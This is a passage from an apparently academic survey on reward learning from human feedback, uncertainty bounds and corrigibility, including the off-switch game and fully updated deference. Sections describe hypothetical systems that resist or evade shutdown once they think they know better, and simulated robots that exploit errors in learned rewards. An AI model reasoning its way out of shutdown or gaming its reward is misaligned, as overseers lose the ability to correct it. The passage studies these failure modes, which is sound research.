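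Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply this idea to rewards learned from human choices. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the weights that make the observed choices most probable.
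2. Construct a region around these weights that contains the true ones with high probability. It is wide in directions that the comparisons say little about.
3. Score every policy by its lowest expected reward for any weights in the region, and choose the policy with the highest score.

In one problem with four actions, a learner that maximises the most likely reward function provably loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. A pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. The loss of the learner that isn't pessimistic can persist only because the comparisons never cover some actions well enough. If a fixed share of the comparisons linked every action to the others, its estimates would converge to the truth.

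Pessimism works with less coverage because the data need to cover only a good policy, not every bad one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) measures coverage by the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain it. The best policy always answers letters, and 39.9% of the letters in the data were answered, so the ratio is about 2.5. If people had answered only 4 of the 1,000 letters, the ratio would be 250, and the standard guarantee would require 100 times as much data. The lower bound for answering would fall to 0.5, and the assistant would file everything instead. If the data contained no answered letters, no algorithm could guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

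This drawback is deliberate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic policy avoids situations where the data are uninformative, even if those situations are very good. It can still compete with any policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also note that their measure of uncertainty can be used to choose which comparisons to ask about next: those between actions whose differences the data cover worst.

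Coverage is harder to achieve when people compare whole sequences of actions. Suppose the best policy always takes a particular action at each of ten steps, and the data contain that action half the time. The ratio of the policy's probability to the data's is 2 for each step, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the whole sequence. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives guarantees that depend on the per-step ratio even though the feedback is about whole sequences.

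Comparisons also reveal little about the size of a difference when people almost always choose the same option. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound in which raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 makes the uncertainty about 30 times larger, and offsetting this takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons. They also say that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks, and they regard the RLHF penalty as a practical approximation to pessimism. Results by Fluri and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail under this approximation in the worst case.

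All these lower bounds rely on the assumed model. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) make this explicit in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, for a learner that must infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, from what the user writes. Their upper bound on the reward error has one term that shrinks to zero as people make more comparisons and another that depends on errors in the learner's model of the hidden facts. A pessimistic learner that lowers its reward estimates to account for only the first term would be overconfident.

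### Bounds from a posterior

A Bayesian learner can calculate how bad a policy might be under the reward functions it still considers plausible. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) draw many reward functions from the posterior, compute a policy's regret under each, and sort the results. With 1,000 independent draws, the 950th smallest regret estimates the level that the true regret has a 95% chance of staying below. They use the 961st instead to allow for the limited number of draws.

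They tested this on 200 random grid worlds with eight kinds of terrain. After a single demonstration, their bound was on average 0.94 above the true regret, and it was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of cases. An older bound, which didn't use a posterior, was too high by 143, although no policy in these worlds could have a regret above 10. The older bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to become as tight as theirs was after one.

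The saving comes partly from assumptions that held in the simulation. The learner had a uniform prior over the reward weights, and the researchers drew the true weights at random from the same set. The demonstrator was also optimal, as the learner assumed. When the demonstrator took a random action on a fifth of its steps and the learner still treated it as nearly optimal, the bound was often too low. Lowering the learner's setting for the demonstrator's reliability made the bound accurate again, but with a real person nobody would know the right setting in advance.

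*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to Atari video games. The learner is given 12 ranked demonstrations but no scores. A neural network first learns a compact description of the screen, and the Bayesian part then learns only how to weight the features in that description. This lets a laptop sample 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes.

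The table compares the learner's average prediction and its lower bound, which 95% of the sampled reward functions exceed, with the true game score. (The predictions use a different scale from the scores.)

| Game and policy | Average prediction | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
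| Breakout, partly trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward, after two more examples | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing, after two more examples | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives for nearly 100,000 steps and looks excellent on average, but the lower bound shows the risk. In Breakout, the lower bound also rejects by far the best player. The demonstrators had scored at most 32 points and never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the data couldn't rule out that hitting those rows was bad. A cautious lower bound can't by itself distinguish a new and better strategy from one that exploits an error in the learned reward. Two more ranked examples, one from the best player and one from the idle one,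 were enough to put them in the right order because they covered situations missing from the earlier data.

### Refusing to return a policy

Pessimism always recommends an option, even if every option looks dangerous, whereas Seldonian algorithms, a framework that Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2019, can return no solution. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), users set a limit, such as a probability of harm of at most 5%, and the algorithm returns a solution only when there is enough evidence that it meets the limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a forerunner in digital marketing, where the user chose a minimum level of performance and the confidence required that the algorithm would reach it.

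Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to language models. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, both from human comparisons. They split the prompts into two sets and use the first to train a candidate that is as helpful as possible within a deliberately strict limit on harm. On the second set, they calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average harm:

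average score + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test responses, and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The second set has to be separate because training selects a candidate that looks good on the first.

Suppose that the limit is zero, the average harm score is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2. With 4,000 test responses and 90% confidence, the upper bound is about −0.06, so the candidate passes. With 400 responses and the same average, the bound is about 0.03, so the algorithm returns nothing, even though the candidate may be acceptable.

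In 30 trials with a required confidence of 90%, Chittepu and colleagues never obtained an unsafe model. If the trials had been independent, 30 safe results would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. The trials used resampled versions of the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, the new method met all of them, while an earlier method without the safety test missed the two strictest.

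The theorem assumes that users' prompts don't change after training and that test scores follow a normal distribution, though other bounds can replace the second assumption. More importantly, "harm" here means the harm model's score. If that model gives a low score to harmful answers full of cat emojis, the algorithm can certify a model that produces them. The limit also applies to the average score, so many harmless answers can offset a few terrible ones.

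### How many clean trials are enough

A designer can avoid relying on a learned measure of harm by having people check the system's behaviour in trials. Suppose that the requirement is to show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, this falls to 5% when

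n = log(0.05) / log(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So the designer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700. Limiting failures to one in a million uses requires about 3 million trials without a failure.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of clean trials needed. A Beta(1, b) distribution is a convenient prior for a failure rate because n clean trials turn it into Beta(1, b + n). The posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.001 is then 0.999^(b + n). With a Beta(1, 1000) prior, this probability falls to 5% after about 2,000 clean trials, so the prior replaces about 1,000 trials. With a Beta(1, 3000) prior, the probability is already below 5%, so the system would be approved without any trials.

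The missing trials may be justified if, for example, a very similar system has already passed them. But the prior makes it easier for a bad system to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure, and a 14% chance of getting through 1,995. The posterior probability is 5% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

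The calculation also requires the trials to resemble later use. Suppose a system always fails in one situation and never in any other, and that situation occurs in one trial in 10,000. The system has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the situation then occurs in a tenth of real uses, the system will fail 100 times as often as the requirement allows. A system that maximises a learned reward may cause such a shift itself by seeking out a situation where the learned reward is too high.

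How strong the prior should be depends on how much harm waiting would do. Brown and Niekum mention a hospital robot that learns from demonstrations how to lift patients out of bed, and suggest that it could request more demonstrations until its possible regret is low enough. At 100 trials a day, a prior worth 1,000 trials would let the robot start work ten days earlier. If nurses can lift the patients safely in the meantime, the delay does little harm and a weak prior is better. If there are too few nurses and patients are getting hurt, ten more days of testing also cause harm. A strong prior would prevent some of that harm if it is right, but would put a dangerous robot on the ward if it is wrong.

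Seldonian algorithms avoid this choice by defining "No Solution Found" as safe. In practice, someone still has to choose a fallback, such as going back to an earlier model or asking a person, and that fallback may have its own risks.

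## Formal models of systems that ask or defer while values are uncertain

One possible fallback is to let a person decide. Designers can impose this as a fixed rule, but deferring may also maximise a system's expected reward, as long as the system is uncertain what people want.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to a person, U. The robot has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and otherwise presses the switch. Acting at once is therefore worth E[U] on average, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain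 from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of deferring is never negative, because the person's decision reveals whether U is positive before any damage occurs, and free information never hurts someone who uses it well.

Suppose that a plan is worth 10 if it is what the person wants and −20 if it isn't.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait | Gain from waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting is still best |
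|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last column, the person is no longer perfectly rational and makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability e. In the second row, waiting is then worth 9.5(1 − e) − e, which falls below 8.5 when e exceeds about 9.5%. A robot that is certain the plan is good loses by waiting for anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about U has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational person. Sometimes that is the right result, as in their example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong makes the same calculation, so it also has no reason to wait for a person who makes mistakes.

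Data can move a robot down the table. Suppose it starts in the first row, the person errs 10% of the time, and the same plan comes up repeatedly. One approval raises the probability that the plan is good from 60% to 93%, and waiting is still slightly better than acting alone. A second approval raises it above 99%, and the next time the plan comes up, the robot does better by acting alone. If the plan is harmful, there is a 1% probability that the person approves it twice by mistake and then gets no further chance to stop it. A confident prior has the same effect without any data, so a robot that starts at 99% never asks this person.

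For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the gain from waiting as

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as U rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person pressed the switch at random, S would be zero, and waiting would only lead to pointless interruptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

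Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants gives it a stronger incentive to wait, but can make it less useful. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence that an action is good, but designers set the robot's initial confidence at 60%. It will then wait even for a person who errs 20% of the time, and earn 7.4 on average instead of the 8.5 it would earn by acting without waiting. In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and strengthening its incentive to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

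### Learning from orders

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to use a person's orders to learn what that person wants. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does what seems best in light of all the orders so far. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, so some orders are mistakes.

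If the robot's model is correct, the best policy for acting on inferred values does at least as well on average as blind obedience, and it amounts to blind obedience only if the person never errs. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were optimal. When the person was less reliable, the eventual advantage of inference was larger but took longer to reach.

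Missing features can reverse this result. For example, a robot that books trains might assume that people care only about price and time. One train costs £20 and takes three hours, another costs £32 and takes two, and a third costs £40 and takes one. A person orders the £32 train because it has a quiet carriage. Whatever weights the robot gives price and time, one of the other two trains scores better, so it never follows the order. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage of inference.

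Milli and colleagues use this difference to detect missing features. A robot that has no prior and uses the most likely weights (with a generous limit on their size) follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. In their test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led to the same choice. If the choices often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. Simulated robots with missing features did better with this test, and the others did as well as they did without it.

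The test doesn't work for a Bayesian robot, because a prior can outweigh a single order even when no feature is missing. A prior also makes the robot's choices depend on its estimate of the person's reliability. Assuming twice as much noise makes the orders count for less against the prior, so the robot may choose differently, whereas without a prior the same assumption doubles all the weights and leaves the best action unchanged.

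### Errors that remove the reason to obey

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers programming errors in the reward function. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot knows everything about the reward function except a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One route is worth 2 − 52θ and the other is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

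The faulty robot calculates that the first route is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. But in the 5% of cases where θ is 1, the route's true value is −50. This lowers its average value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can make up. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, since an order to shut down could only give it information about θ. The faulty robot corresponds to the last row of the off-switch table because its hypotheses exclude the bad case.

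If the designers hard-code obedience to the off switch, people can earn 0.9 on average by directing every robot to the safe route and switching off any that go the other way. But if a faulty robot can find a way around the place where people could switch it off, it will take it. Carey tries two patches:

- Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even the sound robots switch themselves off, so they do no useful work.
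- Giving it the same reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but fails if avoidance brings even a trivial benefit.

Carey also describes a robot that would pass a test of how well it predicts people's orders. It treats two different actions as one, so it predicts every order perfectly but always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently. Carey doesn't estimate how common such errors would be, but an off switch is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong. The theorem about rational people and uncertain robots assumes a correct posterior, which these cases lack. Carey therefore favours a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

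### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, a system may reach a point where people have nothing more to teach it. According to an objection associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the system loses its reason to defer at that point, and may resist shutdown long before then. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the example of a system that considers three utility functions equally probable. When the system starts to pursue the first, its programmers reach for the off switch. The system concludes that the first function is wrong and gives the other two a probability of 50% each.

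Suppose each function ranges from 0 to 1. A compromise between the remaining two would score 0.5 under either. If the system is switched off, people left to themselves would score 0.7 under whichever is true, so it prefers being switched off to compromising. But it could also resist, study people until it knows which function is true, and then maximise that one. If this would score 0.95, after subtracting any value lost during the study, the system prefers to resist. It can prefer this before it has learned anything, as long as it foresees that it could learn.

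Making the true function impossible to learn wouldn't keep the system deferring. The system benefits from deferring only if people behave differently depending on which function is true, and in that case it can learn which one is true by watching them. If no observation could show which function is true, the system maximises the average of the remaining functions, just as it would maximise a fixed goal.

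This is a problem only if the system ends up with the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes a hypothetical system that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. When people panic, it concludes that it chose the wrong colour, asks for their favourite and goes ahead.

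The post reports several replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. He points out that "keep observing" is itself a plan, so the off-switch argument applies to it too. Unless the system is certain that observing is harmless, it should announce the plan and let people stop it. He also objects that the paperclip system gives zero probability to everything people want. A system with a weak prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included a function that gave people 99.9% of the attainable value, they would probably still be much better off than without the system.

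Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can state today would end with an average utility far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off a system built with a perfect rule, but if the programmers got one line of the rule wrong, the system wouldn't let them correct it.

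The post concludes that the two disagree about whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. This could happen in the three-function example because studying people is better than shutting down under both remaining functions. If the programmers still insist on shutdown, the system can only conclude that they are mistaken. If it also considered a hypothesis under which its continued operation does harm, it could treat their insistence as evidence for that hypothesis. Russell is right that the prior has to include such a hypothesis. But a wrong behavioural model can drive the probability of the true reward towards zero even if the prior included it, as in the salad and doughnut example. Uncertainty therefore gives a system a reason to defer while it is learning, but it can't protect people from errors in the assumptions the system learns with.

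### Reading a stated reward in context

Some designs try to preserve uncertainty about whatever the data don't cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to hand-written reward functions. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and checks that it works on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered, and it may drive straight through if it takes her reward function literally.

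Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only in the environment she had in mind. If w is her true reward and w̃ the one she wrote, the model is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected true reward of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so Alice's choice of w̃ is no evidence for one over the other, and the robot's beliefs about lava still come entirely from its prior.

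The exact calculation is usually too hard, because it requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward function that Alice might have written. One approximation is to find the best behaviour for w̃ in the training environment, treat it as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and apply ordinary IRL. β is larger when the robot's model assumes that Alice's design is more reliable.

A robot with this posterior can still cross the lava if it maximises its average reward. Suppose that crossing saves 3 units if lava is harmless and loses 20 if it isn't, and that the prior gives a 5% probability that lava is harmful. Crossing is then worth 1.85 units on average, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the posterior with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities, and their robot goes around. If the lava is in fact harmless, the detour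 wastes 3 units.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. A robot that took the written reward literally went straight through the lava, while a robot using inverse reward design avoided it. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square in training but later disagreed about some squares, where one indicated grass and the other a target. The literal robot relied on a single sensor and went to those squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the designer provided no lava indicator, and the robot had to work from raw measurements that differed between types of terrain. The paper reports that inverse reward design did much better than the literal approach.

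The method protects the robot only if the prior gives some probability to a reward function that penalises lava. The features must also distinguish lava from dirt, or no such function can exist. Finally, the robot must know what the training environment contained. If it wrongly believed that Alice had tested her reward on maps with lava, it would take her failure to penalise lava as evidence that she didn't mind it.

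### Asking, and what questions cost

The robot could also ask Alice about lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same model, in which a designer picks a reward function from a set of options. If the robot can choose the options, it can pick ones for which her choice would help it decide between the hypotheses it is unsure about, rather than, say, two reward functions that differ only on grass. Asking Alice to choose between a reward function that penalises lava and one that doesn't could show whether she wants the robot to avoid it, provided she considers a map with lava on it.

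The formula from the off-switch game also gives the value of such a question. With a reliable answer, the robot crosses only if lava is harmless and earns 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 units on average. Without one, a robot that maximises its average reward earns 1.85, so the answer is worth 1 unit. The robot should ask if taking Alice's time counts as a loss of half a unit, but not if it counts as a loss of 2 units. If the prior gave harmful lava a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, the answer would be worth only 0.02 units. So a system that weighs questions by their expected value rarely asks about dangers that are very unlikely under its prior, and never about those that the prior excludes. Risk-averse planning helps with the unlikely dangers but not with the excluded ones.

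Watching people is easier than questioning them, but it can leave a doubt that a question would settle. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a system sees a person take an action that is optimal under two different goals, its belief in the true goal stays below a limit that is less than 1, even if the person is almost perfectly rational. Suppose both goals start at 50%, and the person takes the only optimal action for the true goal, which is also one of two optimal actions for the other. The action is twice as probable under the true goal, so the system's belief in that goal rises to at most two thirds.

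### Delegating when mistakes are permanent

Some mistakes leave no opportunity to learn from them. Suppose a machine has a red button and a green button. One starts the machine and the other destroys it, and nothing indicates which is which. A learner that has to press one will destroy the machine half the time, however clever it is. Researchers call situations from which a learner cannot recover "traps". Most mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning assume either that there are no traps or that the learner can start again after each attempt.

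*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a bound on regret without either assumption by letting the learner occasionally delegate an action to an advisor. The algorithm is based on posterior sampling, in which the learner draws a hypothesis about its environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. On its own, this could be fatal, because the hypothesis might be wrong about the buttons. Kosoy therefore adds a subroutine that decides which actions to delegate. After seeing the advisor press the green button and survive, the learner can press it without delegating.

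Delegation can reduce average reward only slightly because the learner needs it only occasionally. If the learner delegated 1,000 decisions out of a million and lost at most 1 unit of reward each time, the average loss would be at most 0.001 units per decision. But delegation helps only if the advisor knows how to avoid traps.

Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular time horizon. The true environment must also be among the hypotheses. If a third button is harmless under every hypothesis, the learner has no reason to delegate pressing it, even if it actually destroys the machine.

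### A bound on the probability of harm

A separate guardrail could veto actions that are too likely to cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a guardrail could limit the risk without knowing which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. The average of their risk estimates could be far too low if that member is in the minority, but the highest estimate is never lower than the correct one.

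When some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that it predicts. It then selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. In an invented example, three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
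| B | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average prediction is about 3.7%, so a guardrail that used the average and tolerated a 5% risk would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues' method selects theory B and gives a bound of 30%, so it would block it.

They prove that if the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, this bound holds once there is enough data, because the true theory then has the highest posterior. The selected theory's posterior is no higher, but its product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's, so it must predict at least as much harm. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and until then the bound can be too low. If theory C were true in the example, the real risk would be 90%, three times the bound.

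The proof requires that the true theory have a prior above zero and that no two theories give the same probabilities to all possible observations. The second condition excludes ties such as the one between grass and speed in the park.

Bengio and colleagues also treat observations that depend on one another, as when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. If the true theory has a prior of p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ × p. This is a general property of Bayesian updating, and it holds even if the theories make the same predictions. A guardrail could therefore use the most pessimistic prediction among all theories with a posterior of at least δ × p. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.0005. All three theories in the table exceed it, so the bound rises to 90%.

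If the true theory had a prior of only one in a million, the guardrail would have to consider every theory with a posterior above 5 in 100 million, and for almost any action, some far-fetched theory would probably predict disaster. A higher threshold would make the guardrail more useful, but designers who chose one would be assuming that their prior gives the true theory more probability than it does. They can't check this assumption directly, because they don't know which theory is true.

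## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The proofs so far show what can go wrong for some person, reward function or dataset. A simulation shows what one learning algorithm does in one case, and the experimenter can measure any error because they wrote the true reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people instead of recruiting them because experimenters can't choose a volunteer's biases and don't know the volunteer's true reward function. Experimenters could ask volunteers to describe what they want, but they would have to guess how biased the descriptions were and might never notice a wrong guess.

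However, the experimenter also chooses the data, so a simulation can show that an algorithm is vulnerable to misleading patterns but not how often real data contain them.

### Robots that learned from comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

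For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward function and varied how often it chose random actions, from never to always. The largest dataset contained 324 of the resulting recordings, which varied in quality. The researchers used the true reward function to label the better recording in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a neural network to learn a reward function from these comparisons, then trained a robot for a million steps to maximise it.

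| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 94% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Itch scratching | 7,140 | 92% | 0.3% | 97% |
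| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 93% | 1% | 97% |

With the largest dataset, the learned reward functions nearly always gave the better of two new recordings a higher score, but the robots trained on them still did badly. Too little practice doesn't explain this, because robots that practised just as long on the true reward did well, and each learned reward function scored its own robot higher than the one trained on the true reward (277 against 124 for feeding).

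The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In almost all the recordings, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front. In a simplified version of the task, let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative numbers for positions behind it. A correct reward function might be −|x|, while the network learned something closer to −x. Both give a higher reward at 10 cm than at 30 cm. But if the spoon goes 20 cm past the mouth, the correct function gives −20 and the wrong one gives +20, which is more than the 0 it gives for reaching the mouth. As with grass and speed in the park, comparisons between spoons in front of the face can't distinguish the two functions. Recordings of a spoon behind the head were so rare that a reward function could get them wrong and still be 98% accurate.

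In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed is not part of the true reward, but it correlated slightly with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Suppose the weight is 0.01 per unit of speed. At the speeds in the data, which go up to 5, this adds at most 0.05 to the reward and hardly affects any comparison. At a speed of 500 it adds 5, which may outweigh everything else. The network had correctly learned that folding the arm is worse than reaching the target, but the reward for spinning was larger. The theorem by Fluri and colleagues allows this kind of failure, in which the average error is low but the policy moves into states where the error is high.

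The dataset was also less informative than the figure of 52,326 comparisons suggests. All of them follow from a single ranking of 324 recordings, which a standard sorting method could find with about 2,400 comparisons, and the extra comparisons add no new situations.

More recordings did help with feeding, where success rose from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, success rose slightly, but the average true reward was −43 with the largest dataset, compared with −13 with the smallest and −6 for the robot given the true reward. Tien and colleagues also tested a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward ranked a bad policy above a good one. With 52,326, it ranked the good one higher, although the runner didn't learn that policy in the practice time allowed. For this simple reward, the original error seems to have come from too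 little data.

### What made the errors worse

To find out which measurements the networks were relying on, Tien and colleagues removed those that don't affect the true reward. Reacher's performance improved greatly, and it got worse the more of these measurements they left in. Removing them didn't help the feeding robot, because its misleading measurement was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

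Hiding a relevant measurement from the reward model also reduced performance. Without information about the food, the feeding robot's success fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents. (The 97% comes from a different reward model from the one in the table; on this task, larger networks did better with the largest dataset.) A robot trained on the true reward without this information still succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

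The scratching robot had all the measurements it needed, but whether a scratch is proper depends on a complicated combination of them. The tool has to touch the right place, move far enough from its last point of contact and not press too hard. Neither more data nor a larger network was enough for the robot to learn this. When the researchers added a single yes-or-no feature for whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, performance rose sharply. Such a feature acts as a prior because it makes the right hypothesis easy for the network to express.

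A few mistakes in the comparisons could do a lot of damage. In one test, a simulated person who followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. The learned reward was at least as accurate on new pairs as one learned from perfect labels, but the robot did far worse. One model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than a model with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons.

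Tien and colleagues tried two common remedies, and both failed. The first was a penalty for leaving familiar situations. A second network estimated this penalty by distinguishing the original recordings from the robot's new behaviour. This made things worse, because the robot exploited the second network's errors too. The second remedy was 50 rounds of further training. In each round, the robot made ten new recordings, the researchers used the true reward function to compare these with one another and with the old ones, and both the reward model and the robot trained a little more. The robot still performed poorly. They describe this test as preliminary, and the result is surprising given how much two extra examples helped in the Breakout experiment by Brown and colleagues. One difference is that the extra examples in Breakout only had to put existing players in the right order, whereas here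 the robot kept practising and could find new errors.

### Better questions and stated reasons

Another remedy is to look for comparisons that separate the true goal from whatever usually accompanies it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks with deliberately misleading correlations. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. If the agent in the recordings goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, and a learner may conclude that people want calm water. An agent could then earn a high learned reward by standing still anywhere.

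The method keeps a ranked list of recordings and a probability distribution over the reward network's weights. At each step, it picks the recording whose place in the ranking would reveal most about the weights. The person compares this recording with others until its place is clear. That place gives the preference between it and every other recording on the list, so a few answers produce many comparisons.

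With the same number of questions, this raised the average true reward from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest water task and from 8.7 to 17.7 in one with lava, mainly because the learner settled on the wrong goal in fewer runs. The gain was small (from 10.6 to 11.5) in a task about fetching keys, where most keys in training were yellow. All the methods did poorly in a task about finding a door. Each average covers only five runs, and Chen and colleagues consider the statistical evidence fairly weak. Two older methods that choose one pair at a time were often no better than ordinary training.

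Chen and colleagues kept the noise in the answers low and warn that their method may be sensitive to it. A single mistaken answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce many wrong comparisons. The method also depends on what the recordings show. If none shows the agent standing still away from the goal, no question about them can distinguish calm water from success.

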